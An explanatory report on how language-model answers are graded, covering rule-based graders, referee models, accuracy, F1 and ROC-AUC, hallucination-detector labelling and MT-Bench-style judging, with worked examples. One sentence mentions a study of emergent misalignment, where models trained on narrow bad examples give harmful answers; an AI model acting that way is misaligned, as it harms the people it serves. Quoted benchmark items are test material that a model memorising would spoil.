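# Rule-Based and Model-Based Evaluation of Language Models: Benchmark Metrics, Referee Models and Peer Examination

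## What are the two ways of grading a model's answers?

Researchers measure how good a language model is by giving it questions and grading its answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed procedure for grading the answers and combining the marks. People can do the grading, but much of it is automatic because a benchmark may have thousands of questions and its users want to run it again for every new model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines an automated evaluation as one where scoring happens "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items".

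A grader is anything that turns an answer into a mark. A rule-based grader is a fixed program, such as one that compares the answer with an answer key. A referee model is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. The literature also calls it a judge, an autorater or a model-based verifier, and calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual trade-off. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they tend to mark valid answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. Models can assess free-form writing, but they cost more and may mark the same answer differently on different runs.

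### One question, from prompt to score

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One question, used as a worked example in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal in the Netherlands v Argentina game at the 2022 men's World Cup. The evaluator sends the question to the model as a prompt, often with instructions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the independent research group Epoch AI runs a later version of the benchmark and ends its prompt by telling the model that a wrong guess carries no penalty. The model then replies. The benchmark also stores a reference answer to each question, in this case Wout Weghorst. OpenAI kept a question only if two people, working separately, had arrived at the same answer.

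Suppose the model replies "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game". Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes several rule-based graders that could mark this reply, and UK AISI's *Scorers* describes how each one works. One requires the whole reply to match the reference answer, apart from small differences in formatting, so it would mark the reply wrong. Another searches for the reference answer anywhere in the reply and would mark it right. But this second grader would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" because it contains the right name, even though van Dijk is a wrong answer and the reply is incorrect under OpenAI's definitions.

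For this benchmark, OpenAI gives a referee model the reply and the reference answer, and the referee returns one of three verdicts. The reply with the goal times is "correct", because it contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. The reply with two names is "incorrect", and would still be incorrect if the model had hedged about van Dijk. "I don't know the answer to that question" is "not attempted".

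The referee's verdict is less predictable than the result of a string search. To find replies that confuse the referee, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had it grade each reply ten times at a setting that makes its output more random. They then read the replies on which the ten marks disagreed most. In one, a model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars per hour, while the answer key has 200. The original grading instructions were unclear about whether that is close enough.

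After the grader has marked each answer, a summary metric combines the marks into one benchmark score. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of questions marked correct. A model with 1,600 correct marks on SimpleQA would have an accuracy of 37 per cent. Evaluators choose the metric separately from the grader, and their choice affects the score. If a referee marks ten answers as four "correct", two "incorrect" and four "not attempted", the model is right on 40 per cent of all the questions and 67 per cent of those it tried. Haas and colleagues combine these two shares into an F1 score for their cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Accuracy can be calculated from a referee's verdicts or from the results of a string search, so readers can't tell from the word "accuracy" which kind of grader produced the marks.

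### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader is a classifier that sorts answers into correct and incorrect, and anyone who knows which answers are correct can count its errors. It makes a false rejection when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer correct. The program that required an exact match on Weghorst made a false rejection, and the one that searched for his name anywhere in the answer made a false acceptance.

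Papers often call these errors "false negatives" and "false positives", but which is which varies between papers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that gets credit. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) treats an unmet criterion as the "positive" case, so a false positive there is a criterion that the grader wrongly marks as unmet.

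False acceptances raise a benchmark score and false rejections lower it, but the two rarely cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a referee that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, a weak model that answers 20 questions in 100 correctly gets credit for 18 of its 20 correct answers and 24 of its 80 wrong ones, and scores 42. A strong model that answers 90 correctly gets credit for 81 of them and for 3 of its 10 wrong answers, and scores 84. The errors raise the weak model's score by 22 points, lower the strong model's by 6, and shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 42. They cancel only for a model that is right exactly 75 per cent of the time.

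Measuring a grader's error rates requires a standard that people trust more than the grader. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders for mathematics against such a standard. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o, a strong model, label whether each one matched the answer key. They compared 1,000 of the labels with human judgements and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. (Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect agreement.) By this standard, more than 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected 14 per cent of the correct answers on average.

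The trusted standard in that study was itself a referee model, which people had checked on a sample. The standard can also be a program. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares a referee model's pass-or-fail verdicts on code with the results of running tests on it. More generally, the International Network's guide recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

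The answer key can be wrong too. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and their answers differed from the key 5.6 per cent of the time. Half of the mismatches came from mistakes by the grader or the third person, and the other half from faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or websites that contradicted each other. OpenAI therefore estimates the benchmark's inherent error rate at about 3 per cent. A key can also be too strict. Haas and colleagues replaced single numbers on the key with acceptable ranges, so that the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, could be anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. On the same 1,073 questions, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

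### Kinds of rule, and where rules and referees mix

String matching is the simplest rule. In the first example in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, the question is what the capital of France is, and any reply that ends in "Paris" passes.

With a multiple-choice question, the program only has to find the letter the model chose and compare it with the key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, works like this. The program can still pick the wrong letter. The machine-learning author Raschka gives a deliberately simplified program that takes the first a, b, c or d in the reply as the model's choice. It works when the model replies with a bare letter, but it would read "The answer is D" as A, because "answer" starts with an "a".

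For mathematics, a program can convert both answers to a common form and test whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. The share of correct answers it recognises depends heavily on how well it converts them. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran two checkers from the same software library on 750 answers to problems chosen for being hard to grade. One checker recognised 10 per cent of the correct answers and the other 68 per cent. Such rules may also fail to match answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example given by Huang and colleagues.

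When the answer is a computer program, the grader can run it against unit tests, small checks that the code does what it should. A repair passes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the other tests still do. When the answer is a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement captures the problem its author had in mind.

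Referee models vary mainly in what they receive and what they return. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a referee as a function that takes one or more candidate answers and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. In a pairwise comparison, the referee receives two answers and picks the better one. It may also use a rubric, a list of criteria that it checks one by one. In peer examination, the models under test grade one another and often write the questions as well.

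Rules and referees are often used together. SimpleQA's referee uses an answer key, the typical tool of a rule-based grader. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on olympiad-type problems, applies rules first and sends only the answers they reject to a referee model. On 6,720 answers by one small model, the rules accepted 739, or 11 per cent. The referee accepted another 1,753, which raised the share marked correct to 37 per cent. If every accepted answer was truly correct, the rules found only 30 per cent of the correct answers. *StudyBench* states this assumption openly. If the referee was too lenient, the rules found a larger share.

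### From word overlap to referee models

Translations, summaries and stories have no single right answer, but for years researchers graded them with rules. The best-known rules are BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which count the words and short runs of words that a model's text shares with a reference text. They take little computation, but their scores can easily be wrong. If the reference is "The match was cancelled because of rain", the sentence "The match was not cancelled because of rain" contains all seven of its words but means the opposite. "Bad weather forced the organisers to call the game off" shares only the word "the" with the reference, even though it is a fair paraphrase.

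*LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how to grade machine-written text, describes the methods that came after word counts. BERTScore (2020) and BARTScore (2021) used small language models to compare meanings, and did better than word counts but still not well. In 2023 researchers began giving large language models the kind of instructions they would have given human graders. One such prompt in the survey asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of how faithful a summary is to a football article. The summary says Paul Merson came on as a substitute with seven minutes left, but the player in the article was Andros Townsend. Every word of the summary appears in the article, so counting shared words would not expose the mistake. The referee model rates the summary 2 and gives an explanation about Townsend. In an early experiment that the survey cites, Chiang and Lee had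 two OpenAI models rate stories on a five-point scale and found the results consistent with those of human experts.

### Rank correlation

Much of the case against BLEU and ROUGE, and for referee models, rests on correlation with human judgement. When the aim is to rank models, the usual measure is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how similarly two methods order the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, -1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean that one order is little help in guessing the other. Suppose that people, a referee model and a word-overlap metric each rank five models, with these invented results:

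| Model | People | Referee model | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The most common version, Spearman's rho, uses the difference between each model's two ranks. S is the sum of the squared differences. For n models with no tied ranks, rho = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), and with five models the denominator is 120. The referee's ranking differs from the people's by one place on A and one on B, so S is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The overlap metric's ranking differs by two places on four of the models, so S is 16 and rho is 0.2.

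In this example, the referee ranks the wrong model first despite a high rho of 0.9. Swapping D and E at the bottom of the table instead would give the same rho, but would matter much less to anyone who wants to know which model is best.

Rho also ignores the size of the scores. The referee that turned 20 into 42 and 90 into 84 still put the stronger model first, and if its error rates are the same for every model, it will order any number of them correctly, given enough questions. The ranking can be wrong if the error rates differ between models. With the same error rates as before, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 66, and one that is right 50 per cent of the time scores 60. If something in the weaker model's style leads the referee to accept half of its wrong answers instead of 30 per cent, that model scores 70 and moves ahead.

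## What do accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC measure?

Accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC are older than language models and were used for classification, where a program sorts cases into fixed groups, such as spam and not spam. Researchers now also use them to score models' written answers and to test tools that predict which of those answers are wrong. In these newer uses, calculating the metric first requires judging which answers are correct, and those judgments can greatly change the result.

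### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a model screens 1,000 messages for fraud, and 50 of them are fraudulent. Because the model is meant to detect fraud, the fraudulent messages are positive cases and the harmless ones are negative cases. The model flags 100 messages, and 40 of those are fraudulent.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 positive cases | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
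| 950 negative cases | 60 false positives (FP) | 890 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics all come from these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 930/1,000, or 93 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive: TP / (TP + FP) = 40/100 = 0.40.
- Recall is the share of positive cases that the model finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50 = 0.80.
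- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.53.

A program that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 95 per cent on these messages, two points higher than the model's, but it would find no fraud. Its recall would be 0, and its F1 would also be 0 by convention.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If a model flags only one message and is correct, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.51, but the F1 is 0.04. F1 also ignores true negatives, so the 890 harmless messages that the model let through do not raise its score.

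F1 therefore depends on which class counts as positive. If the harmless messages were the positive class, the same results would give an F1 of 0.96. A macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.75. *ECG for laboratory values* (2026), a study that predicts blood-test results from heart recordings, uses macro averages so that each of its three classes has equal weight whatever its size. A micro average adds up the counts from all the classes and then applies the formula once. When every case has exactly one label, this gives the same number as accuracy, 0.93. A paper could report an F1 of 0.53, 0.75 or 0.93 for the same 1,000 decisions, so readers need to know which kind it is.

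The F1 score for SimpleQA in the previous section uses the same formula. Precision is the 67 per cent of attempted questions answered correctly, and recall is the 40 per cent of all questions answered correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

### ROC-AUC

Many classifiers return a number, such as an estimated probability of fraud, and the user chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more harmless messages. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every threshold. ROC-AUC, or AUROC, is the area under the curve.

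The area has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it this way directly, with ties counting half:

ROC-AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose two fraudulent messages have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a fraudulent message with a harmless one. The fraudulent message has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

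This calculation needs scores. If a model returns only "yes" or "no", there is no threshold to move, and many of the pairs are ties. For the 1,000 messages in the table, the formula would give 0.87, the average of the recall (0.80) and the share of harmless messages that the model let through (0.94). This value describes performance at only one threshold. *CLSGen* (2026), a method for getting probabilities from language models, uses ROC-AUC as its main metric but switches to precision, recall and F1 for models that state their prediction in words, because those models yield no probabilities.

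ROC-AUC measures only the order of the scores, so it leaves out two things users often care about: how many alarms are false, and whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. If half of the 1,000 messages were fraudulent and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would rise from 0.40 to 0.93, but its ROC-AUC would not change. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking right answers above wrong ones and stating accurate confidence are separate abilities. A model that is 70 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated but has a ROC-AUC of 0.5. A model that is 99 per cent confident in all its right answers and 98 per cent confident in all its wrong ones has a ROC-AUC of 1.

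### F1 as a measure of shared words

In question answering, F1 usually measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, ignoring their order. SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of questions about short passages, popularised this version. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark score is the average F1 over all questions.

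If the reference is "July 1969", the answer "It happened in July of 1969" is correct. Two of its six words are in the reference, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. The answer "July 1968" is wrong, but it shares one of its two words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

In extractive question answering datasets such as SQuAD, the answer is normally a stretch of text from a passage given to the model. Researchers typically report word-overlap F1 on these datasets alongside exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared both metrics with referee models in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. Eight open models answered 4,193 questions from four datasets, and three referees received the question, the passage, the reference answer and the model's answer.

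Two of the researchers marked answers to a sample of 200 questions to find out which grader was closest to human judgement. They discarded 39 questions because the reference answers were wrong, which left 1,288 answers. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human marks. Word-overlap F1 reached 0.40 with a pass mark of 0.5, and at most 0.45 with any other pass mark they tried. The three referees reached 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85.

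The sample probably makes exact match look worse than it is. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched its reference exactly, although the model scored 61 per cent on exact match on one of the four datasets and 34 per cent on another. The sample must have over-represented questions on which exact match fails.

Even so, the choice of grader changed the ranking of the models. On Quoref, a dataset about who or what a passage refers to, Mixtral 8x7B ranked seventh of eight on both exact match, with 13.9 per cent, and word-overlap F1. It ranked third, with 81.2 per cent, when graded by the best referee, Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen 2 7B scored higher than Mixtral on exact match, with 33.7 per cent, but lower with the referee, with 61.1 per cent. A model that answers in full sentences can score badly on exact match even if most of its answers are right.

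The referee had its own weakness in marking job titles. Its correlation with the human marks was only 0.35 on those 72 answers, compared with 0.90 on answers that were numbers. For example, one question asks which profession two film-makers had in common, and the reference answer is "actor". A model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the referee accepted but the human marker rejected.

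### ROC-AUC depends on who labels the answers

A hallucination, in this literature, is a fluent answer that is false or that its sources do not support. Hallucination detectors score each answer by how likely it is to be a hallucination, and researchers compare the detectors by ROC-AUC. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses ROC-AUC as its main metric. The positive cases are the wrong answers, so a person or a program must first label every answer as right or wrong.

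For years, papers often used ROUGE-L, a relative of word-overlap F1, to decide whether an answer was correct. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Some papers count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3, and others require 0.5. When the reference is a single word, the score of an answer that contains it depends only on the answer's length. An answer of n words has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, every answer of six words or more fails, even if it contains the reference.

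In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025), a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The twelve-word reply scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". In another example, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on answers by two small models to questions from three datasets. They calculated each ROC-AUC twice, first with ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.3 and then with labels from a referee, GPT-4o mini. They also included three baselines that use only the length of the answers. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, with each method's rank among the nine they tested:

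| Method | ROC-AUC, ROUGE-L labels | ROC-AUC, referee labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 (1st) | 0.634 (6th) |
| Effective rank | 0.925 (2nd) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 (4th) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (5th) | 0.584 (7th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (6th) | 0.729 (1st) |

Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. Effective rank and Eigenscore measure how varied its internal activations are. Semantic entropy comes from asking the same question several times and checking how far the answers differ in meaning. With ROUGE-L labels, all of these did worse than counting the words. With referee labels, semantic entropy moved from sixth place to first, and length fell from first to sixth. (The paper describes the fall in perplexity as 45.9 per cent because it divides by the lower value. Measured from the starting value, the fall is 31 per cent.)

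The accuracy figures help to explain the change. Under ROUGE-L, 7.8 per cent of Mistral's answers to these questions counted as correct, compared with 39 per cent under the referee. Most of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were either real errors or correct answers in long sentences, and length is a good predictor of the second kind. The effect nearly disappeared when answers had the same form as the references. With five short sample answers in its prompt, the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an accuracy of 28.1 per cent on NQ-Open with one kind of label and 29.2 per cent with the other. Perplexity's average ROC-AUC for that model over the three datasets was 0.78 with both.

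Janiak and colleagues also asked people to label 200 answers on which the referee and ROUGE-L disagreed. The referee's labels agreed with the human labels much more closely than ROUGE-L's did (0.72 against 0.14). Because of this selection, we can't tell from these figures how often either method is right about an ordinary answer.

### When wrong labels change the ranking

Some wrong labels are harmless to a ranking. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out which ones. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to:

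measured ROC-AUC − 0.5 = (true ROC-AUC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

When a and b are both 0.9, detectors with true values of 0.80 and 0.70 score 0.74 and 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher. This holds for any number of detectors as long as a + b is greater than 1 and there are enough answers.

The formula does not hold when the labelling errors and the detector's scores have a common cause, such as answer length. One simple measure of uncertainty multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each word. Each probability is below 1, so long answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L also tends to mark long answers as wrong, even when they are correct. A detector that uses this uncertainty measure then gets credit for flagging those correct answers, so its measured ROC-AUC is too high. The same mechanism would lower the measured ROC-AUC of a detector that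 favours long answers.

Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty measures, four models, four datasets and seven ways of labelling answers, and found that the ranking of the measures depended on the labelling method. Length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from comparing embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). It came last when the labels came from referee models, and those labels agreed best with human marks on 450 answers. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, by contrast, length kept some predictive value even with referee labels. The prompts may partly explain the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length.

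They also considered ROUGE-L recall, which drops the precision term and so doesn't penalise long answers. It came closer to human judgement than standard ROUGE-L, but like a string search, it gives credit to a model that lists several answers if one of them is right.

### Referee labels have errors too

A referee's mistakes, like ROUGE-L's, can favour particular detectors, especially those that resemble the referee. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured this on answers that models had written from supplied documents. They labelled the answers once with a referee model and once with several human annotators. Two of the detectors were variants of a referee prompt, one with added examples and one with optimised wording. Their F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.91 on the referee's labels, but 0.69 and 0.67 on the human labels. A small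 model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.71 on the referee's labels and 0.66 on the human labels, so the prompt variants' wide lead over it almost disappeared when humans labelled the answers.

A referee's verdict also depends on its instructions. A short reference such as "1813" does not mention Jane Austen, so a referee that looks for support in the reference may reject an answer for adding her name. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) tested seven referees on 900 answers with human labels. One prompt asked, in effect, whether the reference supports the whole answer, and another asked whether the answer contradicts the reference or states something false. Of the 147 correct answers by Mistral 7B, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 and 24, so strong referees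 can apply the same vague instruction quite differently.

Valjakka and colleagues also found that the ROUGE-L threshold that best fitted the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 that papers commonly use. Even with that threshold, ROUGE-L agreed with the human labels less well than most of the referee models did when given the second prompt.

Papers still label answers in different ways. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, while *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o on the grounds that string matching is unreliable. Papers that use referees also differ in how they label cases where the model declines to answer. Janiak and colleagues count these as hallucinations, but *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers. ROC-AUC values from papers with different labelling rules are not comparable,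 even for the same detector on the same questions.

### Where these metrics are enough

These labelling problems don't arise when every case has a label from a fixed set and people accept the answer key. In Sebastian Raschka's example of a spam filter, any two evaluators will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions once the labels and the metric are fixed. The same is true of multiple-choice questions, if the scoring program reads the chosen letter correctly, and of numerical answers, if it recognises equivalent forms. For such tasks, accuracy is a fair summary when the classes are of similar size and all mistakes are about equally serious. When positives are rare, precision and recall are more informative, and reporting both gives more information than F1 alone.

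Word overlap suits a narrower range of tasks, those where the wording itself matters, such as copying a clause out of a contract. It is least misleading when the model's answers are about as long as the references.

ROC-AUC works well when the labels come from a source independent of the scores and the user needs a ranking or will choose a threshold later. In *ECG for laboratory values*, a model estimates from a heart recording whether the blood level of NT-proBNP, a protein, is at least 300 picograms per millilitre. A laboratory measures the true level from a blood sample, so no one has to compare two pieces of text to check the model's answer.

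## How does a referee model reach a verdict and a ranking?

Evaluators usually follow a procedure from MT-Bench when no fixed label or measurement can determine whether an answer is good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this benchmark, which has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

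### What the referee receives and writes

The referee's prompt is a template, and a program fills in the blanks for each question. The MT-Bench template starts with instructions to judge impartially and a list of criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. The instructions also require a short explanation followed by a verdict in double square brackets. The question and the answers come next, with labels that mark where each answer starts and ends. The models appear only as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

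Two-turn questions needed a special template. When Zheng and colleagues put each turn in a separate prompt, the referee had trouble finding the earlier answer that the second question referred to. They therefore showed it both full conversations in one prompt and asked it to focus on the second question.

Later work kept this design and varied the details. The prompt in *PopAlign* (2024), a method for training models on pairs of better and worse responses, opens with almost the same words. But *PopAlign* has the referee write its own answer before judging the others, and offers five verdicts, ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle.

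### Three grading formats

| Format | The referee receives | The referee returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | Question, one answer, criteria | A rating, such as 1 to 10 | Measuring the quality of open-ended answers |
| Pairwise comparison | Question, two answers, criteria | A, B or a tie | Ranking chat models |
| Checking against a reference | Question, one answer, reference answer | Correct, incorrect or invalid | Factual and mathematical benchmarks |

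Scoring one answer at a time takes the least computation when grading many models. GPT-4 rates each of a model's 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's MT-Bench score. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, scored 2.61. However, a referee may give the same rating to two answers of slightly different quality, and switching referees may shift all the ratings.

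A pairwise comparison can detect smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which *ELSPR* (2025) lists among the main pairwise systems, avoid this growth by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

With a reference answer, the referee only has to decide whether the answer it is judging means the same thing as the reference, which is often easier than solving the problem. The formats can also be combined, as in an MT-Bench template for mathematics questions that contains two answers and a reference.

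### Turning the referee's text into a mark

A program searches the referee's output for the bracketed verdict. If the output doesn't follow the required format, the program has no verdict to record. In one MT-Bench test, this never happened with GPT-4 but happened in 1 to 4 per cent of cases with two weaker referees.

A program can also read the referee's probabilities. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities in *G-EVAL*, an early method for grading summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that referees return whole numbers even when asked for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 out of 5, often dominates. Many texts therefore receive the same rating. G-Eval replaces the single rating with an average weighted by probability:

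score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a referee model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 3 for each of two summaries. For the first, it assigns 0.3 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a rating of 2, so the weighted score is 3.2. For the second, those two probabilities are swapped, so the score is 2.8. Without weighting, both would score 3. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches this method, and its version divides by the total probability of the five ratings because a model may give some probability to other tokens.

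OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so the researchers had it rate each text 20 times and used the share of each rating as estimates. Weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. Its main practical benefit is probably fewer ties.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that give harmful answers after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It uses GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100, once for safety and helpfulness and once for coherence. Each result is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gives to each. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 30 and 0.4 to a score of 40, the answer receives 34.

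### Combining both orders and repeated runs

A referee may favour an answer because it appears first or second, so evaluators often run each pairwise comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. They also describe an option that uses less compute, which is to run each comparison once, in a random order, and rely on the errors to balance out over many questions.

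Averaging probabilities keeps more information. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call the referee twice in each order and average the four results. If the referee gives answer A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, a modest win for A. Under the MT-Bench rule, the same results would count as a tie. Repeating a comparison reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the referee makes every time.

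### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Even then, it may not help if the referee is misled by the answers it is judging. One MT-Bench example asks for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked only the question. When it had to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the right sum, 100 + 90 + 90, but gave the total as 295 and declared the second answer correct.

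Zheng and colleagues tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, which already asked for a short explanation first, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference. The test is small, but it suggests that an independent solution matters more than an explanation.

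For open-ended text, Chiang and Lee (2023) found in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently brought them closer to human ratings. In G-Eval, the referee model instead begins by writing general steps for the task, such as "read the article and identify its main points". The evaluator adds these steps to every prompt, and the referee returns only a number. With GPT-4, leaving out the steps lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.514 to 0.500.

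### Models trained to grade

GPT-4 in MT-Bench is a general model given grading instructions in a prompt, but other referees are trained specifically to grade. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of such models, with 3, 7 or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They check an answer against a reference and output a single letter for correct, incorrect or invalid. The "invalid" label covers replies that break off, endless repetition and refusals.

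The researchers started from general Qwen2.5 models and trained them on about 97,000 graded examples. Just over half were real answers by other models. A quarter were artificial examples based on common referee mistakes, and the rest taught the models to recognise different ways of writing the same formula, such as √8 and 2√2.

VerifierBench is a test drawn from more than 1.3 million answers to questions from existing benchmarks. Three Qwen2.5 models graded the answers, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, then graded the rest with several prompts. Answers on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the answers still in dispute, and after further filtering 2,817 became the test. One of these is a list of words that should be marked incorrect because "octennial" comes before "ocean" in otherwise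 alphabetical order.

These are the average results over four subject areas, with "invalid" counted as incorrect:

| Referee | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier 32B | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 87.5 | 83.4 |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before grading training | 57.9 | 42.1 |

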